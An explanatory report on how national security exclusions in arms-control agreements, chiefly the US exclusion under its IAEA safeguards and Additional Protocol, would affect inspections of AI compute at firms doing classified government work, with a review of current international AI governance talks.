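# National security exclusions and the inspection of firms doing classified AI work

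## What inspectors would check at AI firms, and what classified work changes

Arms control agreements let inspectors into factories, laboratories and stockpiles so that each state can check whether the others are keeping their promises. Many also include a *national security exclusion*, which lets a state keep sites, activities or information from declaration and inspection on security grounds. The clearest example is the United States' right to exclude activities of "direct national security significance" from its agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

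Researchers and some governments are discussing comparable agreements for artificial intelligence, which would limit how developers train or use the most powerful models and send inspectors to check compliance. No such agreement exists yet. If states negotiate one, they will have to deal with exclusions early, because some firms that build these models also do secret work for their governments.

### What there is to check

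*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) in effect examines how Washington and Beijing could each confirm that the other was obeying a treaty on AI. It deals mostly with *AI compute*, meaning the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and how those chips are used. Inspectors would want to know where the chips are, how many there are, and whether anyone is using them in ways the agreement forbids.

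Inspectors can use low-tech methods to find and count chips. They can visit a data center, count the chips and leave security cameras so that nobody can move them unnoticed. Alternatively, a chip can report its own location, for example by answering signals from servers around the world, with the response times showing its distance from each server. This avoids a site visit, but anyone who extracts the chip's private key can fake its location. With either method, Scher and Thiergart would track chips along the supply chain rather than search for covert data centers, which may be hard to spot, because the supply chain is narrow.

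It is harder to check what the chips are doing. A rule on training usually sets a number of arithmetic operations above which a training run needs permission or is banned. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10²⁶ operations as the level that had by then become the standard trigger for extra scrutiny. To check such a rule, Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of every job and inspectors test samples of it, for example by re-running some jobs. The site passes if the hours that remain unexplained are too few for a forbidden run.

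AI compute is commonly measured in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on 10,000 chips. Real runs take two or three times as long because they never use the chips fully. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips can explain 95% of its chip-hours over a year. The unexplained 5% is about 4.4 million chip-hours, too few for a run of 10²⁶ operations, so inspectors can rule out a forbidden run of that size there without accounting for every hour.

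Rules on *deployment*, the use of a finished model, are harder to verify because a finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Scher and Thiergart's most promising suggestion is to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so tightly that they cannot leave one data center, and to watch that data center closely. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the UN, adds that a system might also verify whether a model is serving a particular sector, such as the military.

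Scher and Thiergart expect the great majority of these techniques to need years of research, though they think more physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. In-person inspection is the method that could start immediately, but foreigners may not enter classified sites.

### Why proposals center on large data centers

Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could track them more easily than ideas, which cannot be counted, or data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. The most capable models also need enormous numbers of chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the computing used for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide,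 while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. An inspectorate could therefore concentrate on roughly the five to ten biggest developers and on buildings that draw as much power as a city.

Belfield concedes that the case loses much of its force if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to do more with less computing. Scher and Thiergart expect that, without a treaty, large training runs will take place in a few large data centers because that is convenient. But they argue that a treaty banning such runs would give a cheating state a strong reason to divide the work among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centers too. The UN board points out that a developer could also rent capacity in another country. If training were divided among small sites, a military computing hall much smaller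 than a commercial campus could be large enough to matter.

### From declaration to finding

Verification normally follows a series of steps, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, includes all of them. First, each member state makes a *declaration* of its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the civilian factories that handle certain listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then carry out *routine inspections* of declared sites and compare the declarations with what they find. If another member still has doubts, it can ask for *clarification*, and the state in question has ten days to answer.

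A member that remains unsatisfied can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place on the other state's territory, declared or not. The organization's Executive Council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state cannot refuse, but it may insist on *managed access*, which limits what inspectors can see in order to protect secrets, for example by covering equipment or restricting their routes. In the last step, the *finding*, the inspectors report the facts and the Council considers whether the state has broken the convention. Through 2025 no member had requested a challenge inspection, so the step designed to reach hidden sites is untested.

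In principle, the first step carries over to AI fairly easily. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. The IAEA requires an itemized list of all nuclear material at a facility. The AI counterpart would be a confidential inventory of a data center's hardware, including chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its near-term feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to compel firms to report, and no such body exists.

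Krawec also explains that the IAEA reaches its findings by comparing, about once a year, what a state has told it, what its own inspectors have collected, and what it can learn elsewhere, such as from news reports, trade data and other governments. The agency uses each source to check the others. If a state may withhold a site, the agency gets neither the state's reports on it nor its own inspectors' findings. It then has only outside information, such as press reports and tips, about the places where it would most want a second source.

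### What classified AI work looks like

A *classified workload* is computing on information that the government has classified, usually on a separate network that cleared staff run. Before a firm in the United States can hold classified information at a given site, the government must examine the company, including who owns and controls it, and approve it as a *cleared contractor*. Its employees need personal clearances and a reason to see the particular material. The servers are in a locked room or hall, on the firm's premises or in a building that belongs to a cloud provider or the government, and their network has no ordinary connection to the internet.

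The AI model on that network is often a commercial one. Engineers copy the weights of a model the firm has already trained, carry them across the air gap and load them onto the servers inside. They may adjust the copy to handle secret documents or refuse fewer military requests. The firm's usual monitoring doesn't cover this copy, and someone has to carry in any updates. The questions, answers and logs are secret.

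All this describes running a model for the military. The expensive training took place earlier, in an ordinary data center where inspectors could have seen it, and the classified servers need only enough chips to answer their users. Inspectors who cannot enter the classified site cannot see how the military uses the model, which matters if the agreement restricts deployment, but the training rule is still largely intact.

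When a firm instead *trains* a model for the military, it uses classified material, such as intercepted messages or sensor recordings, to change the weights themselves. The lighter version, fine-tuning, adapts a finished model and may need only a small fraction of the computing used to train the original. At the other extreme, a firm trains a new model from scratch in a classified facility. That takes chips on the scale of a commercial frontier training run, and the model would not appear in any register.

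The same chips can train models and run them, and it is hard to tell from outside the hall which they are doing. Scher and Thiergart discuss a hardware limit that would help. The chips would be wired into groups of, for instance, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links could carry text answers but not the traffic of a large training run. Someone would still have to go inside to check the wiring.

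### The same firm, building and chips

A company might have 100,000 H100-equivalents on one campus, 20,000 of them in a classified hall. The chips in that hall are *withheld compute*, AI compute that a state keeps from routine inspection on security grounds. In a year they supply about 175 million chip-hours, which by the arithmetic above is enough for two or three training runs of 10²⁶ operations at realistic efficiency. Even if inspectors account for every hour of the other 80,000 chips, they cannot tell whether the company is using the hall for such runs or for something else, such as a translation service for analysts.

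Opening the hall could also let inspectors from a rival state learn how much computing the military relies on and when its use surges, which would be useful intelligence in a crisis. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and considers it most acute where basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other strategic information. Even counting chips, the least intrusive check available, involves both location and capacity.

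A rule that protects a firm's military work may also hide its commercial work, depending on what the rule exempts. If it exempts the whole firm, a single defense contract could shield every data center the firm owns. If it exempts a building, it also covers any other work done there. Exempting only the classified workload is narrower, but inspectors would have to rely on the state under inspection to identify the classified jobs, because no one else knows which they are. Operators can also move jobs, and whole racks of servers, between exempt and inspected areas.

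### Where international talks stand

No agreement to inspect AI firms is in force as of early December 2026, and the United States opposes the kind of institution that would inspect them. A White House official said Washington would press members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). President Trump then rejected international regulation of AI before the UN General Assembly (AFP, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

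That same week, by contrast, the leaders of 21 countries, including Germany and Canada, and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States did not join, according to Hallas (2026) in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*.

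Washington and Beijing's talks on AI have so far covered crises but not verification. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and President Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise concerns who gives the orders, so counting chips would not confirm it, and Bessent described no way to check it.

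The British proposal comes closest to inspection. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts could check that developers are managing the risks. The announcement does not define this check, which could be anything from reading a firm's test results to counting its chips. It contains nothing on classified or military systems. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to a Politico analysis summarized in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Britain must first secure agreement on technical standards, despite American reservations and Chinese ambitions.

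Outside government, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Whether such checks should cover classified work is a separate dispute, with four main positions. The first is to let each state decide alone what to withhold, as the United States does under its arrangement with the IAEA. The second is to exempt no AI facility, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes in a draft agreement. The third is to inspect classified computing too, but by methods that keep its content secret. The fourth is to let states withhold some military compute from inspection, up to an agreed limit.

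## How the US exclusion works under its IAEA agreements

### From Johnson's offer to the Additional Protocol

The US exclusion began in 1967 as an exception to a US offer to accept IAEA *safeguards*, the agency's system of record-keeping, monitoring and inspection. Governments were then negotiating the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The draft required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work, but required nothing similar of the nuclear-weapon states. According to the State Department's history of the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets while American competitors operated without inspections.

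On December 2, 1967, President Lyndon Johnson tried to break the deadlock by promising that, once the treaty's safeguards applied, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the two offers helped win over West Germany and Japan. They were meant to share the commercial burden of inspections, not to detect a weapons program, since the United States was already known to have one.

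The United States and Britain together had as many facilities eligible for IAEA inspection as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting them all would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia suggested full inspections only for plants that had advanced designs or mattered in international competition, and the IAEA's Director General accepted those criteria in 1976.

The *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, which took effect on December 9, 1980, turned the speech into a procedure. The United States gives the IAEA an *eligible facilities list* of facilities that have no association with activities of direct national security significance, and the IAEA alone chooses which ones to inspect. The United States may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". It may also move nuclear material from a listed facility to an unlisted one.

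After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons program, some of it near declared sites that the IAEA was inspecting. The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 by approving a model *Additional Protocol*, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement that widens what the state declares and where inspectors may go. The United States signed its own version in June 1998. The Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed an implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in 2009, as World Nuclear News reported in *US Additional Protocol enters into force*.

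Under the 1980 agreement, inspectors visit only facilities that the IAEA has selected. The Additional Protocol applies to everyone in the country who does certain kinds of work, according to the *Additional Protocol* guide by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants. Companies must report uranium mining, the manufacture of nuclear equipment, and some research that involves no nuclear material. The IAEA may then ask for *complementary access*, a short visit to check that a company's declaration is correct and complete. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site.

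### Articles 1.b and 1.c

The US protocol contains every article of the model protocol plus two extra paragraphs. Article 1.b, reproduced in NRC guidance, requires the United States to apply the whole protocol except where that would give the IAEA access to activities with direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them. Because the exclusion covers information as well as locations, the United States can leave a site out of its declaration and also refuse inspectors access to it.

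Article 1.c lets the United States use managed access for the activities, locations and information it may exclude, without giving up its right to exclude them. Every state with an Additional Protocol can manage access under Article 7, but only to protect information useful for making weapons, to meet safety and physical security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. Article 1.c adds national security, a ground that non-nuclear-weapon states do not have.

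The United States alone decides when either paragraph applies. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) includes Senate testimony from Linton Brooks, who then ran the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, that the country could invoke the exclusion "unilaterally and without explanation" and that the IAEA had no right to question it. Kenneth Brill, the US ambassador to the IAEA, had already written to its Director General in April 2002 that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of both paragraphs and did not have to justify doing so to anyone. The IAEA did not reply, and Senate staff who inquired in Vienna found no sign that anyone there objected.

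In his letter, Brill also said that the United States would declare only unclassified activities to which it could give inspectors enough access to check the declaration. In principle, the IAEA can therefore verify every declared site. But it gets no list of what the United States leaves out, and Brill warned that this might include even some activities at civilian nuclear sites.

The United States could set such terms because it accepted safeguards voluntarily. The NPT does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept them. The IAEA also had a different reason for visiting the United States. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work because it may be a violation. In the United States, such work is legal and known to exist. The administration told the Senate that the protocol was not meant to check whether the American declaration was complete, and that it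 expected the IAEA to use visits to American sites mainly to improve inspections elsewhere.

That reasoning does not apply easily to AI. If an agreement limited large training runs in every member state, including the United States, a violation could take place in an undeclared data center. The IAEA precedent shows that other states have accepted an exclusion with no outside review, but the inspections in that case were not meant to test US compliance.

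Brooks argued that the exclusion had limits, saying it was "not a national inconvenience exemption" and was not meant to save anyone from filling out a form. The executive branch drew up principles for using it and showed them to the committee in a classified study, so the public can judge the limits only from the rules that agencies have published since.

### How the Pentagon decides what to withhold

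Several agencies may invoke the exclusion, including the Departments of Energy, Commerce and State and the CIA. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has the most detailed public procedure, set out in *DoD Instruction 2060.03* (2019). The Pentagon declares none of its own activities under the Additional Protocol and uses the procedure mostly to review what other agencies and private firms propose to declare.

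A company might make centrifuges for a civilian uranium enrichment plant and, in the next bay, parts for the Navy. Centrifuge manufacturing is reportable, so the company sends a form to the Commerce Department by January 31 for the annual update that the IAEA receives by May 15. Before the update goes out, the Defense Department's Nuclear Treaty Manager, who coordinates reviews of these entries, receives the draft entry and passes it to the Navy and the rest of the department.

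The Navy has 60 calendar days to respond. If the entry does not involve a location, information or activity of direct national security significance, the Navy must approve it. If it does, the Navy must report it for exclusion. If the Navy lacks the information to decide, it must exclude the entry until the information arrives, and the instruction sets no deadline for getting it. An exclusion can therefore reflect only missing information. The Navy's reply must state whether it is protecting a defense interest, lacks information, or both.

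The Nuclear Treaty Manager combines the replies and sends Commerce the list of exclusions. The remaining entries go to Congress and then to the IAEA. The procedure does not require anyone to tell the IAEA that an entry was removed. The eligible facilities list under the 1980 agreement goes through much the same review, with the same 60-day period and the same default when information is missing.

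The United States can also exclude a site after declaring it. The Navy can request the exclusion at any time, for a fixed period or indefinitely, if it starts new work in the company's building or decides that a threat has changed. The manager then notifies the State Department and the agency responsible for the declaration. Even a facility already under IAEA safeguards can be removed from the eligible facilities list this way.

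The last chance for the US to exclude inspectors comes during a visit. When the IAEA asks for complementary access, a *host team* of US officials accompanies its inspectors and negotiates with them over what they may see. If the team's Pentagon members conclude that managed access will not protect a defense interest, they withhold their agreement, request an exclusion and refer the question to more senior officials. With 24 hours' notice, those officials may not have time to answer, and the Pentagon members must then apply the exclusion until the matter is settled. The inspectors therefore stay out while officials lack information or disagree.

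### What counts as a Pentagon site

How much this procedure can remove depends on what the Pentagon regards as its own. The glossary in the Department of Defense's instruction covers any current or former space, structure, facility or land that the Pentagon owns, leases, funds or uses and that is associated with national security or homeland defense, including training, intelligence, supply, research and infrastructure. This definition could include our company's Navy bay, and it is broad enough to matter to AI firms that sell computing to the military.

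The instruction is inconsistent about this. Its opening policy statement mentions only sites that the Pentagon owns or leases. A later paragraph adds programs, activities and information that the Pentagon funds, if they are associated with military, national security or homeland defense work. Only the glossary includes places that the Pentagon merely funds or uses. An official could therefore find support for either a narrow or a broad reading.

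Other parts of the instruction widen the exclusion further:

- A site with no defense work can qualify if it is close enough to a defense site, or linked to it closely enough, that a visit could give inspectors access to the defense site.
- Associated information can be unclassified as well as classified.
- Former activities count, so the end of a contract does not by itself end the exclusion.

The word "direct" does little to narrow the exclusion, because the instruction counts an activity as having direct national security significance if it is associated with "military, national security, or homeland defense capability or intent", which describes nearly everything a defense department does. The exclusion applies only within the United States, however. For US government assets abroad, the Pentagon has to rely on its agreements with the host country.

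The Pentagon wrote these definitions, and the IAEA never agreed to them. They apply only within the instruction, and the Pentagon can rewrite them, as it did in 2019 when it replaced the 2008 version. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the classified principles that the committee saw are narrower.

### The statute and the contract rule

Congress wrote the exclusion into American law in December 2006. According to the law's opening findings in the U.S. Code, the protocol protects the US right to exclude. Later provisions, in the Code's title on *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, make part of that right a duty. Section 8161 forbids the government to declare, or open to the IAEA, any current or former site of the Departments of Defense or Energy that has direct national security significance. It also bars the government from giving the IAEA information of direct national security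 significance about any place associated with the two departments' activities, so it covers contractors too. A president who wanted to show inspectors such a site as a gesture of good faith would need Congress to change the law.

Sections 8152 and 8153 deal with environmental sampling, in which inspectors test dust, soil, water or air for traces of nuclear material. Sampling worries security officials because it can reveal work that nobody mentioned. The law forbids it in the United States, whether at one location or over a wide area, unless the president determines that:

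- it is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared nuclear work in a non-nuclear-weapon state,
- it will not expose anything of direct national security significance, and
- the United States either has had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA or asked for the sampling itself.

Congress specified that setting a good example to other countries does not make sampling necessary. It was evidently thinking of the argument that had justified Johnson's offer.

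The same law requires the president to tell Congress which sites a revised declaration adds or removes, and why, at least 60 days before the United States sends it to the IAEA. The president must also certify that every agency with a security interest in a declared site has examined that site. However, a site that the Pentagon strikes from the first draft is neither added to the declaration nor removed from it, so the law does not require the president to explain its absence.

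Private firms encounter the exclusion through their contracts. The Pentagon's procurement rules, known as DFARS, require contractors that must report activities under the Additional Protocol to notify the Pentagon program manager responsible for their contract. Under the DFARS section *National security exclusion*, the program manager can then either assess the site's security and work out whether, and how, the IAEA could have access, or send the relevant treaty office a written justification for excluding the location.

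The rule joins those options with "or", so a program manager can ask for an exclusion without first looking for a way to admit inspectors. The rule also covers work the contractor has already finished. The Pentagon, not the contractor, decides what happens next. In the example above, the company's role is to tell its program manager about the centrifuge work.

### When managed access replaces exclusion

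The Pentagon instruction prefers managed access, at least on paper. Officials must use it as far as possible during any IAEA visit and turn to the exclusion only where it will not keep inspectors away from sensitive places and information. When the United States signed the Additional Protocol, it also agreed a *Subsidiary Arrangement* with the IAEA, a technical annex that lists measures the Americans may take. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, they include:

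- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers and electronic systems;
- logging off computers and switching off devices that display data;
- limiting instruments and environmental sampling to the purpose of the visit;
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site.

The Senate treated the list as illustrative, so the United States can add measures as a visit requires. For private sites, *Subsidiary arrangements*, a Commerce Department regulation in the eCFR, allows the government to negotiate a separate arrangement with the IAEA for a particular location if the company asks for one or officials think it necessary.

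Managed access is usually used where unclassified civilian nuclear work happens on the same installation as secret work. If covers and escorts can fully protect the secret work, inspectors can see the civilian part. Mark Esper, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, told the Senate that the Pentagon expected to use managed access instead of the exclusion only at sites that the Energy Department had declared and where the Pentagon also had interests. At sites the Pentagon controlled, its first choice was the exclusion.

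The listed measures suit nuclear inspections because inspectors come mostly to see nuclear material, and the computers are incidental. At a data center, inspectors would be there to inspect the computers, so covering them or logging them off could remove much of the reason for the visit.

### What the IAEA has inspected

The US eligible facilities list has about 300 facilities. David Hanks of the NRC reported in 2021 that the IAEA had selected 21 of them since 1981 and that only one was under routine inspection (Hanks, in *Implementation of IAEA Safeguards within the United States*). The NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* gives 12 as the number of NRC-licensed plants the IAEA has inspected, while another NRC page gives 13.

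| Period | Sites the IAEA visited | Number of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | Six power reactors, six fuel plants, a storage site and an enrichment plant | 209 |
| 1993–2009 | Six sites holding or processing material declared surplus to US weapons needs | About 600 |
| Since 2009 | One plutonium store, under routine inspection | Monthly, as of about 2017 |
| Since 2009 | A fuel plant and a metals company, by complementary access | Two, both in 2010 |
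| Since 2009 | An enrichment plant in New Mexico | Two, in 2014 and 2015 |

The 1980s count, the enrichment plant visits and the monthly schedule come from White-Horton and Lane's *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. The other figures are from Hanks.

In the first period the IAEA took up Johnson's offer roughly as the allies had hoped. It rotated through commercial plants, and by the end of 1984 it had selected every American factory making fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting only. From 1983 to 1985, its inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at the Portsmouth enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio, unannounced a limited number of times. The Energy Department then cancelled the centrifuge project, removed the nuclear material and took the plant off the list.

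The purpose changed in 1993, when President Bill Clinton offered to put surplus weapons material under safeguards to show that the United States would not use it in weapons again. From then until the Senate report in March 2004, every inspection took place at the US government's request. According to Hanks, the government also paid for the inspections.

The pattern has largely continued since the Additional Protocol took effect. The one site under routine inspection is the K-Area Material Storage facility at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the government keeps surplus plutonium that it chose to place under safeguards. By 2020, IAEA inspectors had been visiting for almost twenty years (Savannah River National Laboratory, 2020). In December 2016, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz announced that Washington was beginning to consult the IAEA about monitoring the disposal of six tonnes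 of the plutonium (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2016). The laboratory was still supporting that disposal in 2023 (Savannah River National Laboratory, 2024).

Four commercial plants, three that make reactor fuel and the enrichment plant in New Mexico, send the IAEA regular accounts of their nuclear material but are not routinely inspected. The NRC's *IAEA Safeguards* lists them as reporting only. White-Horton and Lane describe the 2014 and 2015 visits to the New Mexico plant as inspections, but the visits may have been checks of the plant's design information, which the agreement allows at reporting-only facilities.

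The nearest thing to a test of the Additional Protocol in the United States is the IAEA's two complementary access visits, to a fuel plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, and a metals company in Boyertown, Pennsylvania. Hanks's summary mentions no dispute over either visit. Both took place under the 2008 version of the Pentagon's instruction, so as of 2021 no such visit had tested the current rules for a host team that runs out of time.

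The IAEA had reasons other than the exclusion to inspect few US facilities. It has a limited budget and little to gain from inspecting a country that may legally have nuclear weapons, and the administration told the Senate in 2004 not to expect the agency to waste scarce resources there. The IAEA could have chosen many more of the 300 listed facilities and did not, so the small number of visits does not prove that the exclusion kept inspectors away. The removals from the list that have a public explanation also do not look like attempts to hide anything. At Hanford in Washington state, for instance, the plutonium had gone to Savannah River.

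These counts exclude sites that agencies removed before the United States sent the list or the declaration to the IAEA. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected that notices to Congress about deleting sites of direct national security significance might have to be classified, in which case the public could not count those deletions either.

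## First view: each state should decide alone what to withhold

Under this view, an AI agreement would let each member withhold whatever it considers secret, and no inspector, council or foreign court could overrule its decision. American officials and senators made the fullest case for such a right in 2004, when the Senate was deciding whether to approve the US Additional Protocol. They were discussing nuclear sites, so applying their reasons to AI is an inference.

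### The case its holders made

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the position in Kenneth Brill's letter to the IAEA that using the exclusion is "a unilateral prerogative of the United States". It asked the Senate to approve the protocol subject to a formal understanding that included the letter's principles. Inside the government, the department whose secrets are at stake decides whether to use the exclusion, subject to the president's authority.

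One reason for the rule is that outsiders could not review an exclusion without learning much of what it protects. None of the witnesses put it in quite those words, but their position depends on it. For a panel to rule on an excluded building, the United States would have to explain what the building was for. The nuclear case also raises a legal problem. Burk (2004), the State Department's acting head of nonproliferation, told senators in *U.S.-IAEA Additional Protocol* that disclosing weapons information to non-nuclear-weapon states would violate American obligations under the NPT. Many IAEA inspectors come from such states. No treaty imposes a similar duty for AI.

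The committee's own findings complicate this argument. It reported that the IAEA had a consistently good record of protecting the confidential and classified information it obtained in the United States. Committee staff visited the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, and found that the agency tries to keep even its own analysts from knowing for certain where a sample came from. So a foreign inspectorate can apparently keep some secrets. Someone who holds this view could answer that the United States chose which secrets to share, and that nobody can take back a leaked weapon design.

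Another reason is the need for legislative approval. A US treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and senators responsible for the armed forces wanted protection for military sites. John Warner and Carl Levin, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Armed Services Committee, wrote that the exclusion and managed access together "adequately address the security concerns of our Committee". The Foreign Relations Committee then backed the protocol by 19 votes to 0. It recommended giving Congress a fast procedure to vote down any site that the government later wanted to add to its declaration. It proposed no procedure for forcing a site onto the declaration, so this check could only increase what the United States withheld.

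The exclusion helped to win votes, but the Senate might have approved the protocol without it. In 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, although the convention's text gives no member a right to refuse an inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the senators attached 28 conditions that the White House had accepted, and none of those the service lists created such a right. Congress then wrote one into domestic law in 1998. According to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Clinton administration had accepted that law as part of a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. A legislature that finds no exclusion in a treaty may therefore enact its own, and the treaty's other members get no say in the wording. This may be the best practical argument for putting an exclusion into an AI agreement from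 the start.

Supporters of this view also argue that a partial agreement does more good than none. Burk testified that several industrial states, including close American allies, had hesitated to accept the protocol's wider inspection powers. The American promise to accept the same rules, apart from the exclusion, was critical in persuading them, and some allies cited it to their own legislatures. These are the judgments of officials who were asking for a yes vote. By late March 2004, 81 states had signed protocols and 39 had brought them into force, though a few months earlier the head of the IAEA had complained that fewer than a fifth of member states had finished the process. Still, the argument is plausible, because the benefit came from other countries opening up, and inspections in the United States were, by Burk's account, mainly symbolic. An AI agreement could work the same way if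 it aimed to persuade smaller states to accept inspectors, but symbolic inspections in the United States and China would not limit training runs there.

Even a state with sole discretion has to work out what it needs to hide. In a figure published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the protocol would cost US agencies $20 million to $30 million to set up and $10 million to $15 million a year after that. Most of the money would go toward protecting national security and companies' confidential information. The IAEA's additional inspections would cost about $240,000 a year. The Departments of Defense and Energy had assessed the vulnerability of ten sites in 1999 and 2000, but by 2004 they considered the assumptions behind that work out of date. Assessments of data centers would probably become outdated faster, since operators replace chips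 and reassign halls more often than nuclear operators rebuild plants.

### How common such a right is in law

The other nuclear-weapon states also limited what the IAEA may see, mostly by agreeing to narrower protocols. Under the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), Britain reports nuclear research, equipment manufacturing and uranium production only where they involve or are relevant to a non-nuclear-weapon state. The IAEA may ask to visit the places Britain reports. For some of them, Britain may reply that it cannot provide access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way. If Britain limits what inspectors can see or do during a visit, it must still let them do what is needed to settle a question about its declaration.

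Britain's main safeguards agreement lets the government exclude facilities on national security grounds, but its rules on declaration and access have no equivalent of the American Article 1.b. France, Russia and China largely confined their protocols to their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. Each state decided how much to offer, and the IAEA can mostly question only what falls within the offer.

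American law on chemical weapons is more drastic because the treaty itself contains no exclusion. Section 6727 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code lets the president refuse a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The word "may" sets a low bar, and the section covers routine inspections as well as challenge inspections. It does not provide for anyone to review the refusal. In another part of the U.S. Code, Congress expressly barred courts from reviewing the president's use of a related power, the right to object to an individual inspector.

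Under American law, if a site's owner refuses to admit a challenge inspection, officials must show a judge probable cause and obtain a criminal search warrant. The law includes no role for a court when the president keeps inspectors out.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also leaves national security to the member states. It exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private firm does the work, so a firm that sells the same system to an army and a hospital must still follow the act for the hospital. In 2020, in cases about the bulk collection of phone and internet data, the EU's Court of Justice held that invoking national security does not by itself take a measure outside EU law. It is less clear what the court could do about a system that a security service builds and runs itself.

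The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, gives governments more discretion. Article 3 excludes national defense entirely. It also lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Members can discuss disputes with each other or in the convention's conference, which cannot overrule a government.

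The United Nations General Assembly took a simpler approach in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance and limited both to the non-military domain. No state has to invoke an exclusion, because this limit applies to all of them.

| Instrument | Who decides what stays out | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|
| US Additional Protocol | The US government | Nobody outside the United States |
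| British, French and Russian protocols | Each state, mainly through the scope it agreed to | The IAEA can question what the state declares, but has little claim on the rest |
| US law on chemical inspections | The president | The law names nobody; other members could call a refusal a breach of the treaty |
| EU AI Act | Governments for their own security work; regulators where a system's purpose is in doubt | National courts and the EU's Court of Justice, within limits |
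| Council of Europe AI convention | Each member | No court or inspectorate under the convention |
| UN panel and dialogue | The General Assembly, in advance | Neither body inspects, so the question does not arise |

The table shows that governments readily keep military matters out of international rules, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so and still verify a limit. The three AI instruments restrict nothing that an army does, so their exemptions do not reduce verification. Agreements that do restrict armies have tended to let inspectors in. Burk made this contrast in explaining how unusual the American exclusion was. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement that eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles, protect secrets by limiting what inspectors can do. The contrast holds for the treaties' texts, but by then American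 law had given the president the power to refuse chemical inspections for more than five years.

### When the limit binds the state that withholds

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee could accept a very broad exclusion because American nuclear weapons were lawful and there was "little, therefore, for the IAEA to discover here". That reasoning would not hold for an AI agreement that capped American training runs, since inspectors would then have possible violations to look for.

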